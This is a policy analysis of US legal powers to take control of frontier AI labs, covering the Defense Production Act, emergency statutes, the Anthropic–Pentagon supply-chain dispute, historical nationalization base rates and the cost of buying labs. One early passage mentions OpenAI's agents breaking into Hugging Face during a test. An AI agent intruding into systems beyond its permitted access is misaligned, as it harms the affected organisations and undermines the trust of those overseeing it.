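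The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Beijing's account of the meeting included no binding AI agreement either, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, and Xi warned Trump about Taiwan at the meeting.

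An alert channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack unless Washington explained quickly. The channel would do little to stop a deliberate Chinese blockade. It might also slightly increase the US government's power over the labs. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force is already considering such a requirement in the United States.

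The friendly tone may depend on Trump and Xi staying in power. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as they were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Trump is due to leave office in January 2029, about three weeks after Aschenbrenner's window ends.

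## The statutes a US president could use

A president who wanted to take charge of the AI labs, whether after a theft, an accident or the outbreak of war, would need a law that allowed it. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without one, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Congress has given presidents many emergency powers, but it wrote most of them with factories, telephone lines or foreign enemies in mind. Lawyers could dispute how those powers apply to a company whose main product is a set of model weights.

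### The Defense Production Act

The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act on a lab. Title I of the Act lets the president issue priority orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. To use either power, he has to judge that doing so is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. He doesn't have to declare an emergency. The Pentagon places its priority orders under the Commerce Department's rules.

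Allocation is the more powerful of the two and the harder to use. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. A blockade of Taiwan would make this easy to show for AI chips.

The Commerce Department's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for defence orders, a directive requires it to do or not do something, and an allotment limits how much of a resource anyone may use for a particular purpose. The government could use an allotment to bar companies from training a model on more than, say, 100,000 chips without permission. This would be a novel use of the power, and the regulations treat allocation as a fallback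 for when priority orders aren't enough.

The Act makes wilful disobedience a crime, but the penalties are light, with a maximum of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The prison term would worry a lab's executives more than the fine. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Title I also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. A stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extended various expiring programmes and authorities until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The DPA is probably among them, in which case Title I expires on that date unless Congress acts again. The administration was still using other parts of the Act in late October, when Trump announced that he would spend $150 million under it to boost fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* quotes experts who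 doubted it would help).

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A president who stretched the Act to cover AI would therefore have many precedents. But those precedents involve the Act's spending powers, and a firm that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue, so they are weak evidence of how courts would treat an order that a lab wanted to resist.

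### What a DPA order could get from a lab

Suppose the Pentagon sends priority orders to a lab that sells its model on the condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants four things from the lab, and its legal position differs for each.

The first, priority use of the existing model, is plausible. The lab already sells this service, and it would have to find the computing power for the Pentagon even if other customers had to wait. The argument would be about the two conditions. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject an order from a customer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and the lab would claim that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would probably reply that the phrase covers things like price and credit, and that no supplier should be able to use its terms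 to exclude the armed forces. It could add that a lab that has already relaxed its policy for the Pentagon, as Anthropic had, doesn't have regular terms. Both readings are reasonable, so it is disputed whether the government could compel use without the conditions.

Suppose the Pentagon next orders a version of the model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks. Its authority to do this is more doubtful, because a supplier may also reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. The government's best argument is that defence contractors routinely build things to order, and that a lab that already makes special models for the government is in the business of customizing them. The lab would answer that it has never sold a model without these safeguards, and that forcing its engineers to remove them is more like making a company design a new product than making it fill one order before others.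 It might also argue that its choices about how a model responds are protected speech. The outcome is hard to predict.

The Pentagon could plausibly order a copy of the weights to run on its own classified machines if the lab already supplies its model that way. An order for a copy that the Pentagon could modify freely or give to another company would require the lab to give up its most valuable asset, which it has never offered for sale. Officials might instead try to use the allocation power, arguing that weights are a "material". But the original DPA had a separate title that let the president requisition property, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. A court would probably be reluctant to find the same power in Title I.

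The Pentagon can't force the researchers to work. The Act's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The lab might have to assign people to the Pentagon's order, but any of them could resign.

The lab's defences on the first three orders come largely from Commerce's regulations, which the administration could rewrite without Congress. The regulations also allow a company to refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. This exception would protect an unreleased model that the lab is using to automate its own research, the kind Aschenbrenner worries about most. A determined administration would presumably delete it first. But the Act itself excludes employment contracts, so only Congress can remove that exclusion.

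### Seizing a plant

A clause of the Selective Service Act, the law on military conscription, is the closest thing to a takeover power in current law (50 U.S.C. 3816). If the president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, he may order them from any company able to produce them. If the company refuses, fails to deliver on time or won't agree to a fair price, he may take immediate possession of its plant and have a government agency operate it. The government must pay fair compensation, including rent for the plant. Executives who refuse also risk up to three years in prison, which makes the clause a considerably stronger threat than the DPA.

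It fits an AI lab badly, however. It covers a "plant, mine, or other facility" that produces "articles or materials", and a lab could argue that a model is neither an article nor a material. The clause applies to the facilities of the company that refused, but the chips a lab uses often belong to a cloud company that has not refused. And if the government took over the building, it would have to run the lab with staff who were free to leave.

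The clause also applies only after a company has disobeyed. A lab that filled every order would keep its plant and could still decide what else to train and when to release it. The clause is therefore more useful to a president as a threat to enforce a specific order than as a way to start The Project.

### Emergency powers over property and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has any interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The leading labs have foreign investors and customers, so a president could claim that this power covers much of what they do. The Act also contains the words "direct and compel", which a government lawyer might interpret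 broadly as permission to give a lab orders.

That reading stretches the statute. Presidents normally use IEEPA to freeze assets and forbid transactions, and it allows them to confiscate property only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. Congress has also exempted the exchange of "informational materials", which might include some of what a model writes. The government could use IEEPA to keep a Chinese company away from an American model or to freeze a foreign investor's shares, but the law is poorly suited to running an American company.

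Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president more direct control, but he can use its powers over wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. He may then close any facility for wire communication, or have a government department use or control it, as long as the owners receive just compensation. These powers end no later than six months after the war or threat is over. The Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to sending messages, so a data centre that answers customers over the internet might well qualify. A cluster of chips training a new model is a much harder case because it isn't communicating with the public. Section 706 could therefore let a wartime president decide who may use a model, but it would help him less in deciding what the lab trains.

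### Export controls and secrecy orders

Export controls are easier to use than either of these emergency laws because officials can require a licence without declaring an emergency. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond what the law allows.

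An export order aimed at foreigners can also cut off Americans, as with Fable 5. Better identity checks would reduce this effect, because a lab could keep serving Americans at home, whose use isn't an export. Officials can use export licensing to stop a lab from providing a model to someone, but not to make it train a model or deliver one to the Pentagon.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. Such orders last up to a year at a time, or longer during a war or national emergency. An inventor who publishes anyway can go to prison for up to two years, and one who obeys can seek compensation. The act does not cover training methods that a lab keeps as trade secrets and never tries to patent.

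### The supply-chain statutes and the Anthropic dispute

Two more laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic in 2026. That case is the best test so far of what happens when a lab refuses the military's terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't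 anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The restrictions were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead declare it essential to national security under the DPA and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat, so the legal questions in the worked example remain open.

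The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes:

- 10 U.S.C. 3252 allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and explain himself to Congress.
- 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary.

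Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The 2018 law gives a company 60 days to take its case directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, Lawfare). Anthropic filed there on 9 March and sued in California the same day.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

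The government's evidence was weak. It had claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but backed away after Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also pointed out that the DPA threat made no sense if officials thought Anthropic was dangerous. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. But Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

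The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. By then the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates,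 according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about, since "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law.

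Anthropic could win under one statute and lose under the other because their wording differs. But that difference doesn't explain why the D.C. Circuit also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that Lin had accepted in the parallel case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). For AI, that is only a slight exaggeration, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably make a case against any of them. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic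 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that they must still keep Claude out of the defence work the designation covers, whatever happened in California. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company wouldn't allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. That list is longer than the two uses in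 the California record.

Officials can gain influence over a lab's terms without nationalizing it by threatening to exclude it from military contracts. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It held out, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A lab with that much private money can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. But Lin's injunction had also protected Anthropic from the broadest ban, and a smaller lab without that protection might have given in.

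### How much control the laws add up to

The table shows which of the forecast's three decisions each law could cover, and whether it could give the government ownership, assuming a fairly generous reading of the president's powers.

| Law | What labs train | Who may use it | When they release it | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Partly, by rationing chips | Can put the government first | Only indirectly | No |
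| Selective Service Act | Possibly, while the government runs a seized plant | Possibly | Possibly | No, the government pays rent |
| IEEPA | No | Can exclude foreigners | Can block foreign release | Only the property of foreign attackers |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Doubtful | Yes, in or near a war | Probably, by controlling data centres | No |
| Export controls | No | Can exclude foreigners | Can block foreign release | No |
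| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | No, only patent disclosures | No |
| Supply-chain statutes | Only through pressure | Can keep a model out of defence work | No | No |

A president could get priority service from a lab almost immediately, and could ration computing power once it was scarce. By setting up a standing system of chip allotments for large training runs, he could probably make the forecast partly true under existing law. To make all three decisions for the leading labs, he would have to combine several of these laws and read each aggressively. That would be much easier to defend during a war, when section 706 is available and judges are more reluctant to interfere.

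Courts may also be slow to enforce the legal limits. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic within weeks, but the company has been under the other designation since March, and nine months later it was still waiting for a final decision. A government that unlawfully took control of a lab during a crisis might keep it for most of the crisis.

No law in the table lets the president take an American lab's shares. He could negotiate for some, as the government did with Intel, but forcing a transfer would take an act of Congress like Senator Sanders's bill. The Constitution would also require the government to pay just compensation if it took a lab outright, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public.

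## How often states have taken over strategic technologies

A president may have the power to take over an industry and never use it. One way to estimate the chance of a takeover, before considering anything specific to AI, is to collect similar past cases (a reference class) and calculate the share that ended in a takeover (the base rate).

How often states have taken over strategic technologies depends heavily on which cases are counted. Hanna describes dozens of takeovers in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. Because his subject is nationalization, he had no reason to list the industries that the government left alone, which a base rate must also include. Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), includes several of them. It is about "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses, could be worth a great deal of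 money, and matter to national security.

The table below combines these cases with a few other well-known ones. A case counts as a takeover of ownership if the government acquired the main private assets or reserved ownership for itself by law. It counts as a takeover of control if the government gained the final say over how the industry operated or developed. Technologies that the government built itself count only if it also shut private firms out by law, because the forecast is that the state will take over AI work that companies already do.

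| Technology | Period | War? | Who owned it | Who controlled its development | How long state control lasted | Takeover of ownership / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1917–20 | Yes | The Navy, after buying key assets | The Navy | About 3 years | Yes / Yes |
| Railways | 1917–20 | Yes | Private companies | Federal government | About 2 years | No / Yes |
| Telephones and telegraphs | 1918–19 | Yes | Private companies | The Post Office | About 1 year | No / Yes |
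| Aircraft | 1941–45 | Yes | Mostly private firms | Private firms, building to military orders | Weeks or months, at a few firms | No / No |
| Nuclear weapons | From 1942 | Yes | Government | Government, using contractors | Permanent so far | Yes / Yes |
| Computers | From 1945 | No | Universities and firms | The same, with early military funding | None | No / No |
| Rockets | From 1945 | No | Government and contractors | Government from the start | About 40 years, until commercial launches | No / No |
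| Nuclear power | 1946–54 | No | Government | Government | 8 years for reactors, 18 for fuel | Yes / Yes |
| Semiconductors | From 1947 | No | Private firms | Private firms, with early military customers | None | No / No |
| Satellites | From 1957 | No | Government, then also firms | Government at first, then shared | Continues for military satellites | No / No |
| Internet | 1969–95 | No | Government networks, then firms | Government, then firms | About 25 years | No / No |
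| Genetic engineering | From 1973 | No | Universities and firms | The same, under research guidelines | None | No / No |
| Cryptography | From 1976 | No | Universities and firms, alongside the NSA | The same, under export licences | Strict licensing until about 2000 | No / No |
| *Telephones, Britain* | 1912–84 | No | The state | The state | 72 years | Yes / Yes |
| *Military aircraft, France* | From 1936 | No | Mostly the state | The state | Decades | Yes / Yes |
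| *Rolls-Royce, Britain* | 1971–87 | No | The state | A state-owned company | 16 years | Yes / Yes |

### What happened in the main cases

The First World War produced the clearest American takeovers. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, after competing companies had failed to coordinate wartime traffic. The companies kept their property, and the government paid them their average operating income from three prosperous years. Congress let Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph networks in July 1918, and six days later he did so, putting the Post Office in charge. It wasn't ready to run the networks and at first changed little. The Navy went further with radio, taking over about 50 commercial stations, closing the rest, and buying patents and equipment from two leading companies.

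All three industries were back in private hands by 1920. Officials had wanted to keep radio and the telephones, and the rail unions had wanted the government to buy the railways, but none of these plans succeeded. The Navy refused to return the radio business to its former owners because of their foreign connections, so it went to a new American company, RCA.

In the Second World War the US government seized far more companies but rarely took over a whole industry. It seized North American Aviation's aircraft plant in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, because a strike had stopped production. Many of the other seizures Hanna describes also began with labour disputes. Troops removed the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a department-store chain, from his office after he defied the War Labor Board. In late 1943 the government took over the railways to prevent a strike,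 commissioned their presidents as colonels, and gave the railways back after 19 days.

These seizures are weak precedents for The Project because officials mostly wanted production to resume and had no plan to decide what the companies would invent. They are better precedents for a narrower kind of takeover, in which a company refuses a government demand during a war and the government takes control until the company complies.

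Nuclear technology is the main exception. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new federal commission the owner of almost all the country's fissile material and of the plants that produced it. It also banned patents on atomic weapons and imposed strict secrecy on information about them. Truman signed it in peacetime, just under a year after Hiroshima. Private companies still ran many of the plants as contractors. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, but kept the federal monopoly on nuclear weapons.

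Several of the "no" entries in the table are debatable. The armed forces bought nearly everything that aircraft makers built during the Second World War, so they arguably controlled the industry without seizing it. AT&T launched a private communications satellite in 1962, and that same year Congress gave international satellite communications to Comsat, a private company with three directors appointed by the president. The government also funded the early internet and restricted commercial traffic on its main network, but then handed the network to private firms.

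Democracies have nationalized advanced technology in peacetime. Britain's Post Office took over the main private telephone company in 1912, and France nationalized most of its military aircraft makers from 1936. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 because of the cost of developing an engine for Lockheed's TriStar airliner, and a Conservative government nationalized it because the armed forces and airlines depended on its engines. Lockheed was in trouble too, but the US government guaranteed its loans and left it private. The two governments faced much the same problem in the same year, so a base rate for all governments would probably overstate the chance that the United States will nationalize.

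### Calculating the base rate

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a takeover in the next case as (k+1)/(n+2), where k is the number of takeovers among n cases. This is the same as adding one takeover and one non-takeover to the record, so even a small sample never gives an estimate of 0 or 100 percent. The table applies the rule to the 13 American cases. It excludes the foreign cases because they were listed only as examples of takeovers, so counting them would inflate the rate.

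| Reference class | Ownership | Operational control |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 American cases | 3 of 13, so 27% | 5 of 13, so 40% |
| The 5 wartime cases | 2 of 5, so 43% | 4 of 5, so 71% |
| The 8 peacetime cases | 1 of 8, so 20% | 1 of 8, so 20% |
| Peacetime without nuclear power | 0 of 7, so 11% | 0 of 7, so 11% |

War makes the biggest difference to how often the government takes control. In wartime it usually took control of an industry but not ownership, as one would expect if it wanted the industry's output rather than its profits. In peacetime the rates for control and ownership are the same, because the only takeover, of nuclear power, included both. Leaving it out cuts the peacetime rate nearly in half, to 11 percent. That 11 percent comes entirely from the estimation rule, which gives a rate above zero even when there are no takeovers.

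The wartime rate is less reliable than it looks, partly because three of the four takeovers of control happened in one war, under one president, within about 16 months. During the Second World War, the government left the telephone network and commercial broadcasting in private hands, and it took charge of the railways for 19 days but changed very little except wages. Counting these as three more wartime cases without a real takeover would lower the rate for control from 71 to 50 percent.

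The definition of control matters even more. If it means that the government was in charge during a technology's early years, whoever started it, then rockets, satellites, the internet and cryptography (which the NSA developed in secret before universities did) count along with nuclear power. That makes five of the eight peacetime cases and raises the rate from 20 to 60 percent. If controlling exports is enough, every peacetime case except the internet arguably counts, and the rate is 80 percent. People using different definitions could therefore conclude from the same list that states always take control of strategic technology or that they hardly ever do.

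The last of these definitions is close to Leung's main finding. In her three case studies (aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography), as the technology matured, the state increasingly tried to stop firms from spreading it abroad. In 2019 she predicted that the government would use tools like export controls on AI firms, and that the firms would split into those willing to work with the military and those that refused. Both predictions describe growing state influence over companies that remain private, and the suspension of Fable 5 and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fit them well.

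However, her choice of cases makes a takeover look less likely than it might be. She required each technology to have gone from basic research to a mature commercial industry, which excluded any technology that the state had kept entirely for itself. Her longer list of seven candidates included nuclear technology, along with nanotechnology, lasers and microprocessors. If nuclear technology is the only takeover on that list, the rule gives 22 percent, almost the same as the peacetime rate in the table.

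These figures are closer to the chance that a government takes over a technology at some point in its history than to the chance that it does so by the end of 2028. The seven peacetime technologies that the government did not take over have existed for a combined total of about 470 years. One takeover in that time is a rate of about 0.2 percent a year, or 0.4 percent over two years. That is probably far too low for AI, because the risk isn't spread evenly over time. The government took over nuclear technology almost as soon as the bomb's power was clear. If AI's power becomes clear in a comparable way before 2029, most of the risk would fall in the months that follow.

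Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* argues that past federal interventions in particular companies were mostly responses to economic crises, and that the government's purchases of company shares since 2025 break with this pattern. If this is right, a base rate drawn from the twentieth century may understate the chance that the government takes ownership, at least of small stakes.

### Which of these cases AI resembles

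Averages over 13 technologies are less useful if AI is clearly more like some of them than others. What a government does seems likely to depend partly on who developed the technology first, whether it already has a large civilian market, and whether one country could keep it to itself.

The development of AI looks more like that of genetic engineering than that of rockets. Leung calls AI a "civilian-first" technology. The Pentagon funded much of the early research, but academics and then companies made most of the advances, and the government never built comparable expertise. By 2017, Amazon was spending $16.1 billion a year on research and development of all kinds, about three times what the US government budgeted for autonomous and unmanned systems in 2019. When Congress reserved nuclear technology for the state in 1946, the government already had the laboratories, the plants and most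 of the experts. To take over AI, the government would have to get all of these from the AI companies.

Comparing civilian markets supports the same conclusion for peacetime. There was no nuclear power industry in 1946, so the Act took no customers from anyone. The aerospace industry already existed, but Leung found that nearly all its firms relied on government contracts, which gave the state much more power over them than it had over biotechnology or cryptography firms. The leading AI labs sell mainly to private customers, and Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

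A large civilian market protects an industry from state takeover much less in wartime. The railways were about a twelfth of the American economy when Wilson took control of them, and millions of people relied on the telephone when he took that over in 1918. Their importance to ordinary life was part of the reason for the takeovers, because a breakdown would have damaged the war effort. If businesses, hospitals and the armed forces all come to depend on a few AI models, the labs' position will be more like the telephone company's in 1918, and the wartime base rate will be more relevant to them.

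It is harder to say whether one state could monopolize AI. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and Congress could hope to keep it that way for some time by controlling materials and secrets. Parts of the AI industry are also highly concentrated. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But any American monopoly would need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands. Models are also harder to keep exclusive than chips. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months.

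Oil may be a better comparison than the atomic bomb. Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer it in *Digital oil*, partly because private companies dominate both the oil and AI industries, and both have vulnerable supply chains. During the Second World War, the US government rationed fuel and briefly seized some refineries, but the industry stayed private. If AI followed the same pattern, the US government would ration computing power in an emergency and discipline a few companies, but would not take over AI research.

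The oil analogy is less reassuring outside the United States. Mexico nationalized its oil industry in 1938, Iran did so in 1951, and many other producers followed. Most of them were taking a valuable resource from foreign companies. The United States doesn't have that reason to nationalize OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American. But a government that depended on an American lab's data centres on its own territory might see its position as similar to that of the oil producers.

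Together, the three features make AI more like the technologies that the US government left in private hands than like nuclear weapons. They would support a peacetime estimate for government ownership somewhat below 20 percent, but they are not a good reason to lower the wartime estimate for control.

### If superintelligence has no precedent

Aschenbrenner could reply that none of this history is relevant, because no earlier technology could automate science or make every other weapon obsolete. If superintelligence is that different, the history of semiconductors and genetic engineering is very weak evidence about whether states will take it over.

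The history of the atomic bomb gives this reply some support. A forecaster who made a list like the one above in 1944, without knowing about the Manhattan Project, would have found wartime takeovers of control that ended soon after the fighting. The best peacetime precedent was regional. In 1939, the Tennessee Valley Authority bought most of a private electricity company's power plants for about $78 million. Nothing on the list would have suggested that Congress was about to create a permanent state monopoly over an entire field of physics and engineering, which is the case that most resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast.

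But without a precedent, we can't know whether the base rate is too high or too low. Superintelligence might give the government an unprecedented reason to take over the labs. It might also give the labs unprecedented wealth and political influence, or make officials so dependent on the labs that they wouldn't dare to disrupt them. People also often say that a new technology is unlike anything before it. Leung notes that talk about AI tends towards such extremes, and she deliberately makes conservative predictions, assuming that this time is unlikely to be very different. That is a sensible starting point, but we can't use a method that assumes continuity to judge whether a break is coming.

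People who expect AI to be unprecedented still find history useful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that governments will stop leaving AI to private companies once it becomes strategically important, and that no one has given a credible account of how a light-touch approach could last. Its open research questions include how the private sector usually develops national-security technology and what we can learn from past partnerships.

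One way to use the base rate despite the doubt is to assume that the right reference class depends on how officials come to see AI. If they see it as another atomic bomb, the class is nuclear technology alone. Nuclear weapons and power fell under the same law, so they count as a single case. That makes one takeover out of one, and Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent chance of nationalization. If officials see AI as an ordinary strategic technology, the class is the other seven peacetime cases, and the rule gives 11 percent. The overall estimate then depends on how likely officials are to see AI as another atomic bomb.

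| Chance that officials see AI as another atomic bomb | Chance of a peacetime takeover |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 80% | 56% |

The 67 percent is little more than a guess, because it rests on a single case. But the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about the first column, which Aschenbrenner thinks will be close to 100 percent by the time AGI arrives. Officials' behaviour up to late 2026, including the decision to sell advanced chips to China, suggests a much lower figure so far. That figure could change quickly. In July 1945 hardly anyone in Congress knew that the atomic bomb existed, and little more than a year later the Atomic Energy Act was law.

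## Objections from cost, talent and politics

Some critics of the forecast think that American dislike of state ownership, together with the differences between today's AI labs and atomic energy in 1946, would prevent a takeover even if officials wanted one. Congress could reserve atomic energy for the state without buying anyone out, because the government already owned the plants. The AI labs have shareholders, rely on staff who can resign, and now make up a noticeable part of the stock market.

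### What it would cost to buy the labs

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave a frontier lab a public market price. According to Anthropic (2026), the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion worth privately. The total was $119.5 billion. The $81.3 billion first reported excluded the private sale and some extra shares that the banks took up later. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. By 1 December it was trading at about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). OpenAI is still private but has been looking for investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

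At those prices the two labs together would cost $2.65 trillion. For comparison, the federal deficit for the year to September was $1.99 trillion, or 6.2 percent of GDP, according to Reuters' *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (2026). That implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year.

| Item | Amount | Share of GDP |
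|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's economy | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| US defence spending, fiscal 2026 | $917 billion | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, at the valuation it is seeking | $1.25 trillion | 3.9% |
| Anthropic, at its price on 1 December | $1.4 trillion | 4.4% |
| Both labs | $2.65 trillion | 8.3% |
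| All federal spending, fiscal 2026 | $7.4 trillion | 23% |

Buying both labs would cost nearly three years of defence spending, and the government still wouldn't own Google DeepMind, which has no share price of its own. Its parent, Alphabet, recently lost 13 percent of its market value, about half a trillion dollars, after reporting quarterly results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That implies Alphabet was still worth more than $3 trillion. The government could try to buy DeepMind alone, but would have to separate it from Alphabet, whose chips, data centres and products it uses.

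The government would also have to cover the labs' losses. Exame reports that OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. At that rate, the loss would be $54 billion a year. If the government borrowed the purchase price at 4.5 percent, interest would add about $119 billion a year.

These sums are enormous but not impossible. The federal government borrowed this much in 2021, when its deficit was $2.77 trillion, although that was during a pandemic. Unlike pandemic relief, the money would buy companies that might eventually make a profit. The price would probably fall once investors expected a takeover, though compensation rules might stop the government from benefiting from a fall it had caused.

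The usual reply to the cost objection is that the government could control AGI development without buying the companies. It would only have to pay for the work it wanted done, and it could easily afford a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. According to The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026), President Trump has already called for an increase in defence spending of close to $500 billion. That is almost four times the scaled-up figure in the table.

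This reply deals with the purchase price but assumes that private investors would keep paying for the data centres. The capital spending figures in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, more than the entire 2026 defence budget. Some of that money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some is spent abroad. But if government control deterred even a third of this year's spending, Washington would have to provide about $240 billion a year or accept slower progress.

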